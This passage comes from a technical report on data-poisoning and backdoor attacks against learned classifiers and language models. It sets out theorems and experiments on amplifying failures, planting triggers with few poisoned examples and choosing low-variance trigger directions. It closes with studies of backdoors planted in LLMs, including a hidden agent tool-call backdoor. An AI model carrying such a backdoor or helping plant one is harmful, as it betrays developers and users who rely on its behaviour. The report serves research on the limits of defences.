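A bound that does not depend on d is more useful for large models. Hanneke and colleagues proved that, for any source and any basic learner, splitting the data into blocks and voting gives a targeted error of at most six times the error the basic learner would have after training on about 1/(7η) clean examples. If η is 0.1%, that is about 143 examples. A filter built on a capable language model might misclassify only 1% of mail after training on 143 clean messages, and the vote would then keep the targeted error to at most 6%, regardless of how many weights the model has. But the guarantee covers only the vote, so it does not protect a single model trained on all the data, which is what developers normally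 build. It also assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the language model.

The worst-case rate dη may not fall as training sets grow. Since η = k/n, the rate equals dk/n, so for a model of fixed size, a fixed number of poisoned examples matters less as n increases. But developers tend to enlarge their models as they collect more data. If d grows in proportion to n, the rate depends only on k, and 100 poisoned examples could be as dangerous among a billion training examples as among a million. This extrapolates from theorems about yes-or-no labels to models that write text, so it is at best a hint.

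Experiments on smaller models give some support to the link between flexibility and risk. Gao and colleagues attacked several standard learners on real datasets and found that the more accurate ones, such as convolutional neural networks, were more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. They suggested that complex models fit their training data more closely, which makes it easier to force a mistake on a particular input. Dropout and L2 regularization, two common ways to limit this close fitting, did not help.

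## Can poisoning turn a rare failure into a near-certain one?

The rates in the previous section show how many inputs an attacker could target successfully, but an attacker with one fake invoice cares only about that invoice. A learner trained on clean data sometimes gets a particular input wrong by chance, which may give the attacker a small initial advantage. Suppose a filter catches the invoice only if its million training messages include at least one earlier copy of the scam, correctly marked "spam". If training sets contain 4.6 copies on average, about 1% contain none, and a filter trained on one of those lets the invoice through.

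Let μ be the probability that clean training produces some bad outcome, here 1%. Saeed Mahloujifar, Mohammad Mahmoody and their co-authors have proved in a series of papers that an attacker can raise the probability of that outcome above μ for any learner, often using only correct labels. The bad outcome can be anything the attacker can check in the trained model, such as a mistake on one message or an overall error above 5%.

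"Unavoidable" here means that the attack works against every learner on every data source, provided that clean training already fails often enough. The earlier lower bounds relied on a data source chosen to defeat the learner, whereas these theorems apply to whatever source the developer has. How far the attack raises μ depends on what the attacker controls.

### When chance picks the examples

In p-tampering, the weakest attack in these papers, the attacker can replace each training example with independent probability p but must label every replacement correctly. In the realizable setting, the overall error still approaches zero with more data, but the attacker can make a mistake on one input more likely. In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, Mahloujifar and colleagues gave an attack that raises the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from μ to at least about μ/(1 − p + pμ). With p =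 20%, for example, a 1% probability rises to at least about 1.25%.

A supplier can also attack in this way using only genuine messages, by leaving some out. At each turn, the supplier either keeps the next message or swaps it for another genuine one. This raises the chance of failure less than full p-tampering does, but about 1.2 million genuine messages are enough to produce a poisoned training set of a million.

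The missing-scam example shows why an attacker in this position can't gain much. The attacker's best strategy is to replace every copy of the scam within reach, but that is only a fifth of them. The average number of copies falls from 4.6 to 3.7, so the chance that there are none rises from 1% to 2.5%.

### Controlling some of the sources

Developers often combine data from several suppliers, and an attacker may completely control some of them. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) proves that an attacker who controls s of S sources can raise the probability of a failure from μ to μ^(1 − s/S). If μ is 1%, controlling one fifth of the sources raises it to about 2.5% (0.01^0.8), half raises it to 10%, and four fifths raises it to about 40%.

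Whenever a source the attacker controls has to supply an example, the attacker draws a plausible one and simulates the rest of the data collection and the training. The attacker submits the example if the resulting model has the bad property, and otherwise repeats the process with a new one. With μ = 1%, the first example takes about 100 simulated training runs.

If the attacker controlled every source, this procedure would produce only bad training sets, in the same proportions as clean data would produce them, so each bad set would be 1/μ = 100 times as likely as before. If the attacker controls a random fifth of the sources, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means implies that each bad set becomes at least 100^(1/5), or about 2.5, times as likely on average. Adding up the probabilities of all the bad sets gives the 2.5% above. The same argument covers p-tampering, where it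 raises the earlier bound from 1.25% to 2.5%. The missing-scam example shows that no general bound can be higher.

That average is over all the ways of choosing which sources to control, and some choices can help the attacker much more than others. Suppose there are five sources and every copy of the scam comes from one of them. An attacker who controls that source can make the failure certain, but gains nothing by controlling any of the other four instead. The theorem guarantees only that some choice of sources does at least as well as the average.

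The attacker may also be able to corrupt only a share p of what each controlled source sends, in which case the exponent becomes 1 − ps/S. For example, an attacker who controls one fifth of the sources and can corrupt half of what they send raises μ from 1% to 1.6%.

To run the simulations, the attacker must be able to draw samples that resemble every source's honest data. Mahloujifar and colleagues accept that this assumption may seem too generous to the attacker, but argue that a security definition should assume the attacker has any information that might leak. Their theorem also covers federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending updates instead of raw data. In that setting, the attacker only needs to see how the honest updates change the shared model.

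### Choosing which examples to replace

An attacker who can choose which examples to replace is far more dangerous. In the missing-scam example, the attacker can find the copies of the scam and replace them with other genuine messages. A million clean messages contain ten copies or fewer about 99% of the time, so ten replacements raise the failure probability from 1% to about 99%.

Most failures depend on more examples than this, but *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proved that a number of replacements proportional to √n is enough, whatever the failure depends on. The proof uses concentration of measure, the tendency of quantities that depend on many independent choices to stay close to their average.

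A training set's distance is the smallest number of examples that must be replaced to make it bad, so a set that is already bad has distance 0. Changing one example changes the distance by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, then implies that the distance of a random training set is t or more below its average with probability at most e^(−2t²/n). The same bound applies to distances t or more above the average.

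Let a be the average distance. A share μ of all training sets have distance 0, which is a below the average. Therefore μ ≤ e^(−2a²/n), which rearranges to

a ≤ √(n/2) · √ln(1/μ).

So if bad training sets are not too rare, the average training set must be close to one. The limit above the average shows that all but a share γ of training sets have a distance of at most a + √(n/2) · √ln(1/γ). Together, these give the number of replacements that is enough to make the bad outcome happen with probability at least 1 − γ:

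√(n/2) · (√ln(1/μ) + √ln(1/γ)).

For a million examples and μ = γ = 1%, about 3,000 replacements, or 0.3% of the data, raise the failure probability from 1% to 99%. The table shows how the number of replacements changes with n and μ when γ is fixed at 1%.

| Failure probability before the attack (μ) | n = 10,000 | n = 1 million | n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 (3%) | 3,000 (0.3%) | 30,000 (0.03%) |
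| One in a million | 410 (4.1%) | 4,100 (0.41%) | 41,000 (0.041%) |
| One in a trillion | 520 (5.2%) | 5,200 (0.52%) | 52,000 (0.052%) |

Making the failure ten billion times rarer, from 1% to one in a trillion, less than doubles the attacker's work. More data helps only by increasing the number of examples the attacker has to replace, and those examples make up a smaller share of the total.

For some outcomes the attacker does need about this many. Suppose that half of all mail comes from phones, and that a filter lets the invoice through only if more than 501,163 of its million training messages came from phones. About 1% of clean training sets exceed that threshold by chance. To succeed 99% of the time, the attacker must also be able to push sets with as few as 498,837 phone messages over the threshold, which takes about 2,300 replacements.

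The attacker can keep every label correct by turning one clean training set into another that could also have arisen by chance. Each replacement is a genuine kind of message with its correct label, so the attacker could claim to have collected it honestly.

### Can the attacker find the replacements?

The proof shows that a nearby bad training set exists, but not how to find one. An attacker who tried every combination of 3,000 replacements would never finish. If finding a bad training set were always that hard, a developer could rely on that difficulty for protection, as encryption relies on the difficulty of certain mathematical problems.

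Mahloujifar and Mahmoody largely ruled this out in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018). Their attack runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. It handles examples as they arrive, while the attacker in the existence proof has to see the whole training set first. However, it may replace many more examples. For a million examples and μ = 1%, their bound for reaching 99% is about 460,000 replacements on average, nearly half the data. The bound becomes useless once μ falls to around 1/√n, which is 0.1% here.

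*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed this weakness. Its attacker keeps a running estimate of the chance that training will end badly, given the examples so far. In the million-message example, the attacker replaces a message if some other message would raise this chance by at least 0.3% of its current value, or if the message that arrived would lower it by at least that much.

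In the 2018 attack, the attacker instead looked for changes in the chance that exceeded a fixed size. When μ is very small, a single message can reduce the chance to zero with a change smaller than that, and the attack then fails. An attacker who looks for proportional changes will always notice such a message.

The replacements are easiest to count by tracking the logarithm of the chance, which has to rise by ln(1/μ), from ln μ to zero. Each replacement raises it by at least λ, about 0.003 here, while each message left alone lowers it by at most λ²/2 on average. With the best choice of λ, the attacker makes at most √(2n · ln(1/μ)) replacements on average. That is again about 3,000, only twice the average needed according to the existence proof.

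This count assumes that the attacker knows the chances exactly. Etesami and colleagues showed that estimates from simulated training runs are good enough, and that using them changes the number of replacements by at most a constant factor. The attack runs in polynomial time, but it can still be impractical. Measuring a 1% chance to within 0.3% of its value takes roughly ten million simulated training runs, and the attacker needs new estimates for every message. That might be possible for a tiny filter, but not for a large model. The theorem rules out a general proof of safety based on computational difficulty, but this particular attack poses little danger to a developer of large models.

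### What if clean training never fails this way?

The efficient attack needs μ to be non-negligible, which in cryptography means at least one over some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². Its running time grows as μ shrinks, because an attacker who never sees the failure in a simulation can't tell which messages make it more likely. The existence proof works for far smaller values, as the table shows, but μ still can't be zero.

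A backdoor is such a specific failure that its μ may well be zero or close to it. Nothing in correctly labelled mail would train a filter to block ordinary spam but let through all spam containing "marmalade lighthouse". If no clean training set produces that behaviour, the attacker has nothing to amplify under these theorems. They apply better to ordinary mistakes, such as letting through one borderline invoice.

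But a learner can be vulnerable even when μ is tiny. In the report's first example, the attacker planted the marmalade backdoor with only 50 mislabelled messages among 100,000. If honest users make this exact labelling mistake once in a billion messages, the chance of 50 such mistakes in one clean training set is about 10^−264. The formula then gives about 6,000 replacements, although 50 are enough. It can greatly overestimate what an attacker needs in a particular case because it has to cover every possible learner and failure.

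The failure also has to depend on the data. If a learner fails for 1% of its private random choices whatever data it receives, it will still fail 1% of the time after poisoning. The √n theorem therefore covers deterministic learners, including those that reuse a published random seed, and outcomes that the training set alone determines, such as "this training set leads to failure at least half the time".

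A developer can't easily check that μ is small enough. If they trained 100 filters on fresh clean data and all of them caught the invoice, that would suggest μ is at most a few percent. μ could be one in a million, but even then the attacker would need only about a third more replacements than at 1%.

The theorem also shows how reliable a learner must be on clean data to withstand poisoning. Suppose a developer wants a filter to catch the invoice at least half the time, even after an attacker replaces any 10,000 of its million training messages. The filter's chance of missing the invoice when trained on clean data must then be below 10^−76. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's example of a "seemingly benign" failure probability, one in 1,000, is far too high.

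Some learners are very unlikely to produce certain bad outcomes on clean data, so these attacks don't contradict the guarantees on overall error. With η = 1% and plenty of data, the fewest-disagreements rule keeps the overall error close to 2% or below in the realizable setting. For this learner, an error above 5% is so unlikely on clean data that the attacks can't make it likely. An attacker might still make an error above 0.01% go from rare to nearly certain, but that would do little harm. Etesami and colleagues also distinguish such defences, which limit the size of the error, from their attack, which raises the probability of a yes-or-no event.

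### One vulnerable input or many?

These results may also seem to conflict with the previous section, where a learner could bring the targeted error to zero as long as η fell towards zero. Here, an attacker can make a failure nearly certain with about √n replacements, which is also a vanishing share of the data as n grows.

The amplification theorem concerns a single input on which clean training already fails with probability μ, whereas the learnability theorem concerns the share of all inputs on which an attacker can succeed. Under Gao and colleagues' definition of learnability, the learner only has to be right on most inputs. Hanneke and colleagues point out that the attacks in the amplification papers might raise the error on a particular input from 0.01 to 0.5, but that these papers do not address what fraction of inputs is vulnerable.

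Two filters can both have an average error of 0.1% after clean training on a million messages. The first spreads its errors evenly, so every message has a one in 1,000 chance of being misclassified, depending on the training set. An attacker could make this filter 99% likely to misclassify any chosen message by replacing about 3,400 training messages. The second filter always misclassifies the same 0.1% of messages and only those. Its targeted error could be as low as 0.1%. An ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish the two filters.

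A learner can therefore withstand a small poisoned share by making its errors as predictable as possible, as the block-voting learner in the previous section does. With 10,000 blocks of 100 messages, if each block model has a 10% chance of misclassifying a given message, the vote on clean data fails with a probability below 10^−2000. About 1,000 models will be wrong, and an attacker who replaces 3,000 messages can change at most 3,000 more models, so a clear majority will still give the right answer. This attacker can flip the vote only on messages that the block models get wrong roughly 20% to 50% of the time.

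## When does a learning problem leave room for a hidden trigger?

The amplification theorems assume a mistake that clean training already produces occasionally, but a backdoor is rarely such a mistake. A backdoor attacker instead exploits behavior that clean data don't determine. If no honest message contains "marmalade lighthouse", two filters can agree on all honest mail and still treat the phrase in opposite ways. The developer has no evidence for preferring either filter, so a few poisoned messages can determine which one is learned.

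Manoj and Blum worked out which learning problems leave such questions open. In their theorem, a backdoor is "unavoidable" if every learner that fits all its training data will pick it up. This claim is narrower than those of the earlier theorems, which covered every possible learner.

### Memorization capacity

The setting is realizable, and the learner uses empirical risk minimization, the fewest-disagreements rule from the earlier sections. A trigger is a *patch function*, which turns any input into another input with the same correct label. The attacker chooses a trigger and a target label, say "not spam", then takes k random spam messages, adds the trigger to each and labels them "not spam".

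The earlier condition was that some function in the class fits all the examples without error. The trained model must also give the target label to nearly all spam that carries the trigger, however much clean data the developer collects.

Whether such an attack exists depends on the problem's *memorization capacity*. This is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the class can label in every possible way while still answering correctly on clean data with probability 1. Both labels have to be compatible with perfect accuracy, so these sets can contain only inputs that have zero probability in clean data. To count possible backdoors, one considers only the sets that an allowed trigger can produce. (More often, the term means the number of arbitrary data points that a network can fit, as in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026).)

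The capacity is at most the VC dimension d, which measures the full flexibility of a class. The capacity measures only the flexibility that remains after clean data have constrained the class as much as they can.

Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor exists exactly when the capacity is at least 1. If it is, the class contains a function that answers correctly on clean data and gives the target label to triggered inputs, and enough poisoned examples will lead the learner to such a function. Conversely, suppose a backdoor works. If triggered inputs made up even a small share of clean data, a backdoored function would mislabel them, and a large enough clean sample would rule it out. Triggered inputs must therefore have zero probability in clean data. The correct and backdoored functions give these inputs opposite labels, so the capacity is at least 1.

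An attacker facing a capacity of 5 can plant five backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

### Words that honest mail never uses

Suppose honest mail uses only 7,000 of the 10,000 words that the filter weights. The other 3,000 weights have no effect on any honest message, so the attacker can use each of them for a separate backdoor. The capacity is therefore at least 3,000. In general, if clean data occupy only s of the d directions available to a linear classifier, the capacity is at least d − s.

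Suppose the filter adds up the weights and treats a message as legitimate if the total is zero or more. All training messages score between −8 and 8, and "marmalade" is one of the unused words. If the filter gives "marmalade" a weight of 16, spam that contains the word scores at least 8 and gets through. Honest messages keep the same scores because none of them contains the word. This filter therefore fits the clean and poisoned examples perfectly.

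The learner may choose some other function that fits the data, but with enough poisoned examples, nearly any choice will contain the backdoor. The poisoned messages act as the training set for a second learning problem, "label triggered spam as legitimate". By the usual theory of learning from clean data, a function that fits k examples of this second problem will fail on at most a share ε of triggered spam, with probability at least 1 − δ, if k is at least a constant times

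(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The number of clean examples, n, does not appear in this formula. Clean messages never contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence against the backdoor, however many there are. The attack will therefore still work even if the poisoned fraction η = k/n falls towards zero as the developer collects more data.

The required k can be large, though. For the 10,000-word filter and ε = 1%, it is about a million, ignoring the constant. Fifty messages were enough in the first example because an ordinary learning algorithm would pick up the phrase they share. The formula also covers an algorithm that fits each of the 50 messages using that message's unusual words instead of the shared phrase. For large neural networks, the formula is of little use because d is enormous. Manoj and Blum also caution that arguments based on VC dimension don't explain how neural networks generalise.

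The attacker may not need to know which directions are unused. If d is much larger than s, a random direction lies almost entirely outside the part of the space that clean data occupy. With s = 100 and d = 1,000,000, about 1% of a random trigger's length lies inside that part. Manoj and Blum showed that such a trigger works if every clean example is further from the correct boundary than this overlap could move it.

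### Problems with no room

Some problems have a capacity of zero, such as learning the crude filter that marks a range of message lengths as spam, provided that every possible length occurs in honest mail. Any trigger that changes a message's length gives it a length that some honest messages also have, so a filter that mislabels that length will make errors on clean data.

Linear classifiers can also have zero capacity. Manoj and Blum considered boundaries that pass through a fixed central point, with clean data spread throughout a solid region such as a ball. Tilting the correct boundary by any amount puts a wedge of the ball on the wrong side, so the tilted classifier mislabels the clean data in that wedge.

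Even when clean data fills the input space, there is room for a hidden trigger if the model class is more flexible than the correct answer requires. Suppose a filter looks only at the exact time a message arrives, and all mail that arrives between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. is spam. The correct answer changes twice a day. If filters in the class can change their answer ten times a day, they have eight changes left over. Singling out one instant takes two changes, so a filter can memorise exceptions at four instants, such as exactly noon, even though mail arrives at all hours. A single instant has zero probability when time is continuous, so these exceptions do not reduce accuracy on clean data.

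The definition depends on inputs having a probability of exactly zero. If one honest message in a billion mentions a marmalade lighthouse, the phrase no longer adds to the capacity, because a large enough clean sample would contradict the backdoor. But a sample of 100,000 messages will almost certainly not contain the phrase, so the attack will work as well as before. A capacity of zero is reassuring only if the training set is large enough to include the rare inputs that an attacker might use. Even then, it rules out only backdoors that leave clean accuracy intact, not other kinds of poisoning.

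In another case, a backdoor is possible but shows up during training. Suppose every clean message lies at least a distance γ from the best boundary, and the trigger can move a message by at most γ. The developer requires legitimate mail to score at least 1 and spam at most −1, and limits the slope of the score to 1/γ, which is just enough to fit the clean data. To let a triggered spam message through, the score would have to rise from −1 to 1 over a distance of at most γ, a slope of at least 2/γ. No permitted filter is that steep, so with enough poisoned examples, some training loss will remain.

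A developer would need to know γ in advance to use this test. It also assumes that some filter fits the clean data perfectly, which is rarely true of real mail.

### How strong the trigger has to be

Most real data vary at least a little in every direction, so a trigger has to be strong enough to stand out from ordinary variation. The capacity theorem doesn't address this requirement. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who adds the same vector to a randomly chosen fraction η of the training inputs and gives them all the target label.

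They found that a backdoor's success depends on η (the poisoned share of the training data), the length and direction of the trigger, and how the clean data are distributed. A large η damages accuracy on clean inputs, while a small one makes the backdoor unreliable. Suppose a model misclassifies 0.01% of the mixed training distribution. If η is 1%, the backdoor fails on at most 1% of triggered inputs, even if every error falls on one. If η is also 0.01%, the backdoor could fail on every triggered input, so the low error rate no longer guarantees that it works. Their bounds also include a term for how much triggered inputs overlap with clean ones.

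For data with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction in which clean data vary least. Poisoned data then overlap least with clean data, so the model can learn both the original task and the backdoor with little conflict. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, a trigger in the first direction can be a tenth as long for the same overlap.

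Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if the error on clean and triggered inputs stays within a constant factor of a clean model's error. The clean model improves with more data, so this standard becomes stricter as the number of training examples, n, grows. If the clean data follow a bell curve, their overlap with a copy shifted by a trigger of length t falls roughly as e^(−ct²), for some constant c, while the clean error falls as a power of n. For the overlap to shrink as fast as the clean error, t² must grow in proportion to ln n. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles ln n, so the trigger only needs to be about 41% longer. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length works there, which helps explain how attackers can backdoor image classifiers with changes that people can't see.

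Wang and colleagues tested a backdoor on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using a square in the corner as the trigger. Raising the square's pixel value from 15 to 30, on a scale of 0 to 255, increased the backdoor's success rate from 87% to 99%. But a stronger trigger in the training data doesn't always help the attacker. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) varied the trigger's strength in training while keeping it fixed at test time, as when an attacker can put only a small sticker on a road sign. They proved that for regularised linear models, which are penalised for large weights, the success rate first rises and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger.

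This happens because a model needs only a small weight to fit a strong trigger. If the training trigger has strength 10, a weight of 0.1 raises the score by 1. A test trigger of strength 1 then raises it by only 0.1. But if the training trigger is very weak, the model barely learns it. Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoned data. They also confirmed that the direction of least variance is the most damaging.

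Wang and colleagues left open whether an attack could succeed as η approaches zero when clean data vary in every direction. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how strong a trigger must be as η shrinks, using a simple model with unlimited data. In a linear classifier, the poison's effect on a triggered input grows as η times the square of the trigger's strength, so reducing η by a factor of 10,000 requires a trigger 100 times as strong. They compared this with a classifier that can also learn one new feature, the square of the input's position along a chosen direction. The poison turns this feature into a trigger detector, whose effect grows as η times the fourth power of the trigger's strength, so the same reduction in η requires a trigger only ten times as strong.

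On data modelled on handwritten digits, with η = 1% within the attacked class and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against the second classifier and 15% against the linear one. Analyses of linear models may therefore underestimate the risk to neural networks, which learn their own features. Under the formulas of Seddik and Seddik, low-variance directions are also the easiest for the attacker to exploit, although their text describes the opposite.

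### A single poisoned example

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. Earlier proofs for a single example required the attacker to know all the training data or their exact distribution. Their attacker needs to know only the number of clean examples n, the largest length R of any clean input, the range of scores the model gives, and the training method and its settings.

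The attacker picks a random direction and creates one example of length r in that direction, with the target label. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every clean example. Let τ be an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and any clean example. The learner is a linear classifier that minimises half the squared length of its weight vector plus C times the training loss. An example adds to the loss whenever its score on the correct side is below 1.

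The proof is by contradiction. Suppose training has finished and the poisoned example still scores below 1. It then pulls the weights in its own direction with a force proportional to Cr². Each clean example can resist with a force of at most CτRr, so all n of them together can resist with at most CnτRr. The penalty on large weights adds less than 1. If

Cr² > CnτRr + 1,

the poisoned example wins, so the weights cannot be at their optimum, and training has not really finished. At the true optimum the poisoned example must therefore score at least 1. Solving for r gives the length that guarantees this:

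r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the poisoned example to a new input. If clean scores are never below −5, adding five times the poisoned example raises any score by at least 5, which is enough to reach the target label.

The guarantee requires a very conspicuous poisoned example. With n = 1,000, R = 1, τ = 0.1 and C = 1, its length r must be about 100, which is 100 times the length of the longest clean example. With scores between −5 and 5, the trigger is 500 times as long as the longest clean example. Adding a large enough vector to the inputs of any linear filter, clean or poisoned, makes it give almost all of them the same answer. The poisoning ensures that this is the answer the attacker wants. Manoj and Blum require the trigger to preserve an input's correct label, but Peinemann and colleagues do not. A message with an addition 500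 times its own size is probably no longer the same message.

The size also grows with the amount of clean data. For 10,000 features and a 99% chance that the random direction is suitable, r is about 44 for a thousand clean examples and about 57,000 for a million.

If the attacker knows a direction that clean data do not use, the clean examples do not counteract the poison, and r only has to exceed 1/√C. With C = 1, one message marked "not spam" that contains only the word "marmalade", twice, is enough. Spam with a score of −5 then gets through if the attacker adds the word ten times. Peinemann and colleagues proved that the filter's answers on clean mail do not change, because the weight on the unused word is independent of the other weights.

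This is far below the million messages in the capacity theorem. The penalty on large weights makes the learner fit the poisoned message in the simplest way, by putting weight on the word in it. The capacity theorem has to cover learners without that preference.

The proof for neural networks covers ReLU networks, a standard type whose units output zero when their input is negative. It tracks the lengths and angles of the examples through each layer and shows that a long enough poisoned example still dominates. It assumes very wide layers, a limit on how far training moves the weights from their random starting values, and no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input). Without bias terms, an input ten times as long produces an output ten times as large. If the trigger is much longer than the original input, the input with the trigger added is close to an enlarged copy of the poisoned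 example, so the network gives it the same label.

In experiments on seven datasets, poisoned examples much shorter than the bound were sufficient. One poisoned example produced a fully reliable backdoor in both linear classifiers and neural networks. On Spambase, where the filter was trained on about 2,000 real emails, neither the poisoned example nor the trigger was longer than the longest clean example. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned image was within the normal range, but the trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image. The bound is larger because it assumes that all clean examples counteract the poison as strongly as possible, whereas in real data many of their effects cancel out.

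Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether an outlier filter would catch the poisoned example, and they describe evading such filters as an open problem. A poisoned example 100 times as long as any other would be easy to find, but one whose length is within the normal range might not be.

The table shows how what the attacker needs in these theorems changes as the developer collects more clean data. For Seddik and Seddik, the growth rates come from holding the number of poisoned examples fixed, which makes η fall as 1/n.

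| Theorem | Amount of poison | Strength of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum, unused direction | Fixed number | Fixed |
| Wang and colleagues, normally distributed data | Fixed share | Grows as √(ln n) |
| Seddik and Seddik, learned feature | Fixed number | Grows as n^(1/4) |
| Seddik and Seddik, linear classifier | Fixed number | Grows as √n |
| Peinemann and colleagues, random direction | One example | Grows slightly faster than n |

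As clean data grows, an attacker can keep both the number of poisoned examples and the strength of the trigger fixed only if the trigger lies in an unused direction. Seddik and Seddik's result therefore only partly explains the experiments they apply it to, in which backdooring a language model took a nearly constant number of documents. In their formula, 10,000 times as much clean data would still require a trigger ten times as strong with the same number of poisoned examples.

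### Which assumptions a defender could break

All the guarantees for a fixed number of poisoned examples assume that the learner tries to fit every example it receives. Gao and colleagues' learner instead trains on a small random sample, which would probably leave out all 50 poisoned messages among 100,000, but probably also the genuine newsletter from the Marmalade Lighthouse café.

A milder change is to penalise models whose output changes sharply when the input changes slightly. This is similar to the limit on steepness in the large-margin case. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) proves that this kind of penalty weakens backdoors but also makes the model less able to fit its data.

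The developer could also remove unused directions, for example by deleting words that honest mail never contains. But once the poison is in the training set, "marmalade" looks like any other rare word. Deleting every word that appears in fewer than 100 messages would stop an attacker with 50 messages, but not one with 150. The developer could instead insert rare words at random into copies of the training messages and keep the original labels. Many messages containing "marmalade" would then be correctly labeled as spam, so the backdoor would no longer fit the data.

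Both methods become harder to apply as models become more flexible. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a filter that also uses pairs of words has about 50 million possible pairs, most of which will never occur in honest mail. For a model that responds to the meaning or style of a text, nobody could list all the unused directions.

Limiting the length of inputs would be the easiest defence. Rejecting everything longer than R = 1 rules out the one-example attack in a random direction, in the form that Peinemann and colleagues proved, because that attack needs a length of 100. The limit gives much less protection if the attacker knows an unused direction. The attacker can then use k identical poisoned examples of length r to give that direction a weight of Ckr or 1/r, whichever is smaller. With C = 1, a hundred examples of length 0.1 produce a weight of 10. A trigger of length 0.5 then raises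 the score by 5, and adding it to a message of length 0.8 gives a total length of 0.94, which is still under the limit. The attacker needs about a hundred poisoned examples instead of one, but all of them are shorter than ordinary messages.

The developer could also try to find and delete the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum proved that, under certain assumptions, a method that does this well enough also yields a model that resists backdoors, and that the reverse is also true.

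## Do language models behave as the theory predicts?

The capacity theorem implies that more clean data does not necessarily protect a model from a fixed number of poisoned examples, because text that never contains the trigger is no evidence against the backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that language models mostly behave this way. But the theorem's estimate of how much poison an attacker needs is far too high.

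Experiments of this kind show that models learn a backdoor under standard training, but they can't show that the risk is "unavoidable", because another training method might not have learned the backdoor from the same data.

### The 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the team repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

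The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure the effect, the team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of 50 already meant visibly garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the usual training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so η fell by a factor of about 22 without weakening the attack.

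"Near-constant" is a fair description, but testing only three document counts doesn't locate the threshold precisely. The number of documents needed is somewhere between 100 and 250 at each size. It could have grown by a factor of 2.5 between the smallest training set (6 billion tokens) and the largest, or roughly as n^(1/4) in the training set size n, without changing which runs succeeded. The better evidence is that, with 500 documents, the backdoor emerged in all the models after they had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents, however much clean text came in between.

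Souly and colleagues then planted a different backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. This backdoor switches the model's output from English to German. The team resumed training from copies that Pythia's developers had published from many points in its original training. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. With the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) held fixed, four fully poisoned batches were enough whether the model had already trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000.

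The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when the team packed many of them into the same batch. The model updates its weights once per batch, so the researchers suggest that it may need a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the attack, but they did not test this.

### A constant number can still be large

Developers usually fine-tune a language model after its main training by training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples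 gave a success rate above 80%, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

A formula that they fitted to the GPT-3.5 results shows how weak the effect of clean data was. If s is the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor works, then approximately

s = (2/n)^(0.9^k), or equivalently ln(1/s) = 0.9^k · ln(n/2).

The attack works perfectly when ln(1/s) is zero. Each additional poisoned example reduces it by about 10%, while clean data increase it only through the logarithm of n. The number of poisoned examples k needed for a given success rate therefore grows as log log n. For 80% success, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises k by only about 17%. The formula fitted to the Pythia runs doesn't contain n. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the fitted formulas are poor guides to much larger datasets.

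The number of poisoned examples needed varies a great deal. In the GPT-3.5 experiments with 1,000 examples, it rose from 20 to 90 when the team cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make an agent (a model that can take actions, such as running programs) issue a hidden tool call. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when nearly half the training set was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000. It depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training set, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

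Clean data can even help the attacker by keeping the backdoor hidden. In *SilentCall*, 31 of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. With fewer clean examples, the behaviour tended to appear on ordinary prompts too, where a developer would notice it.

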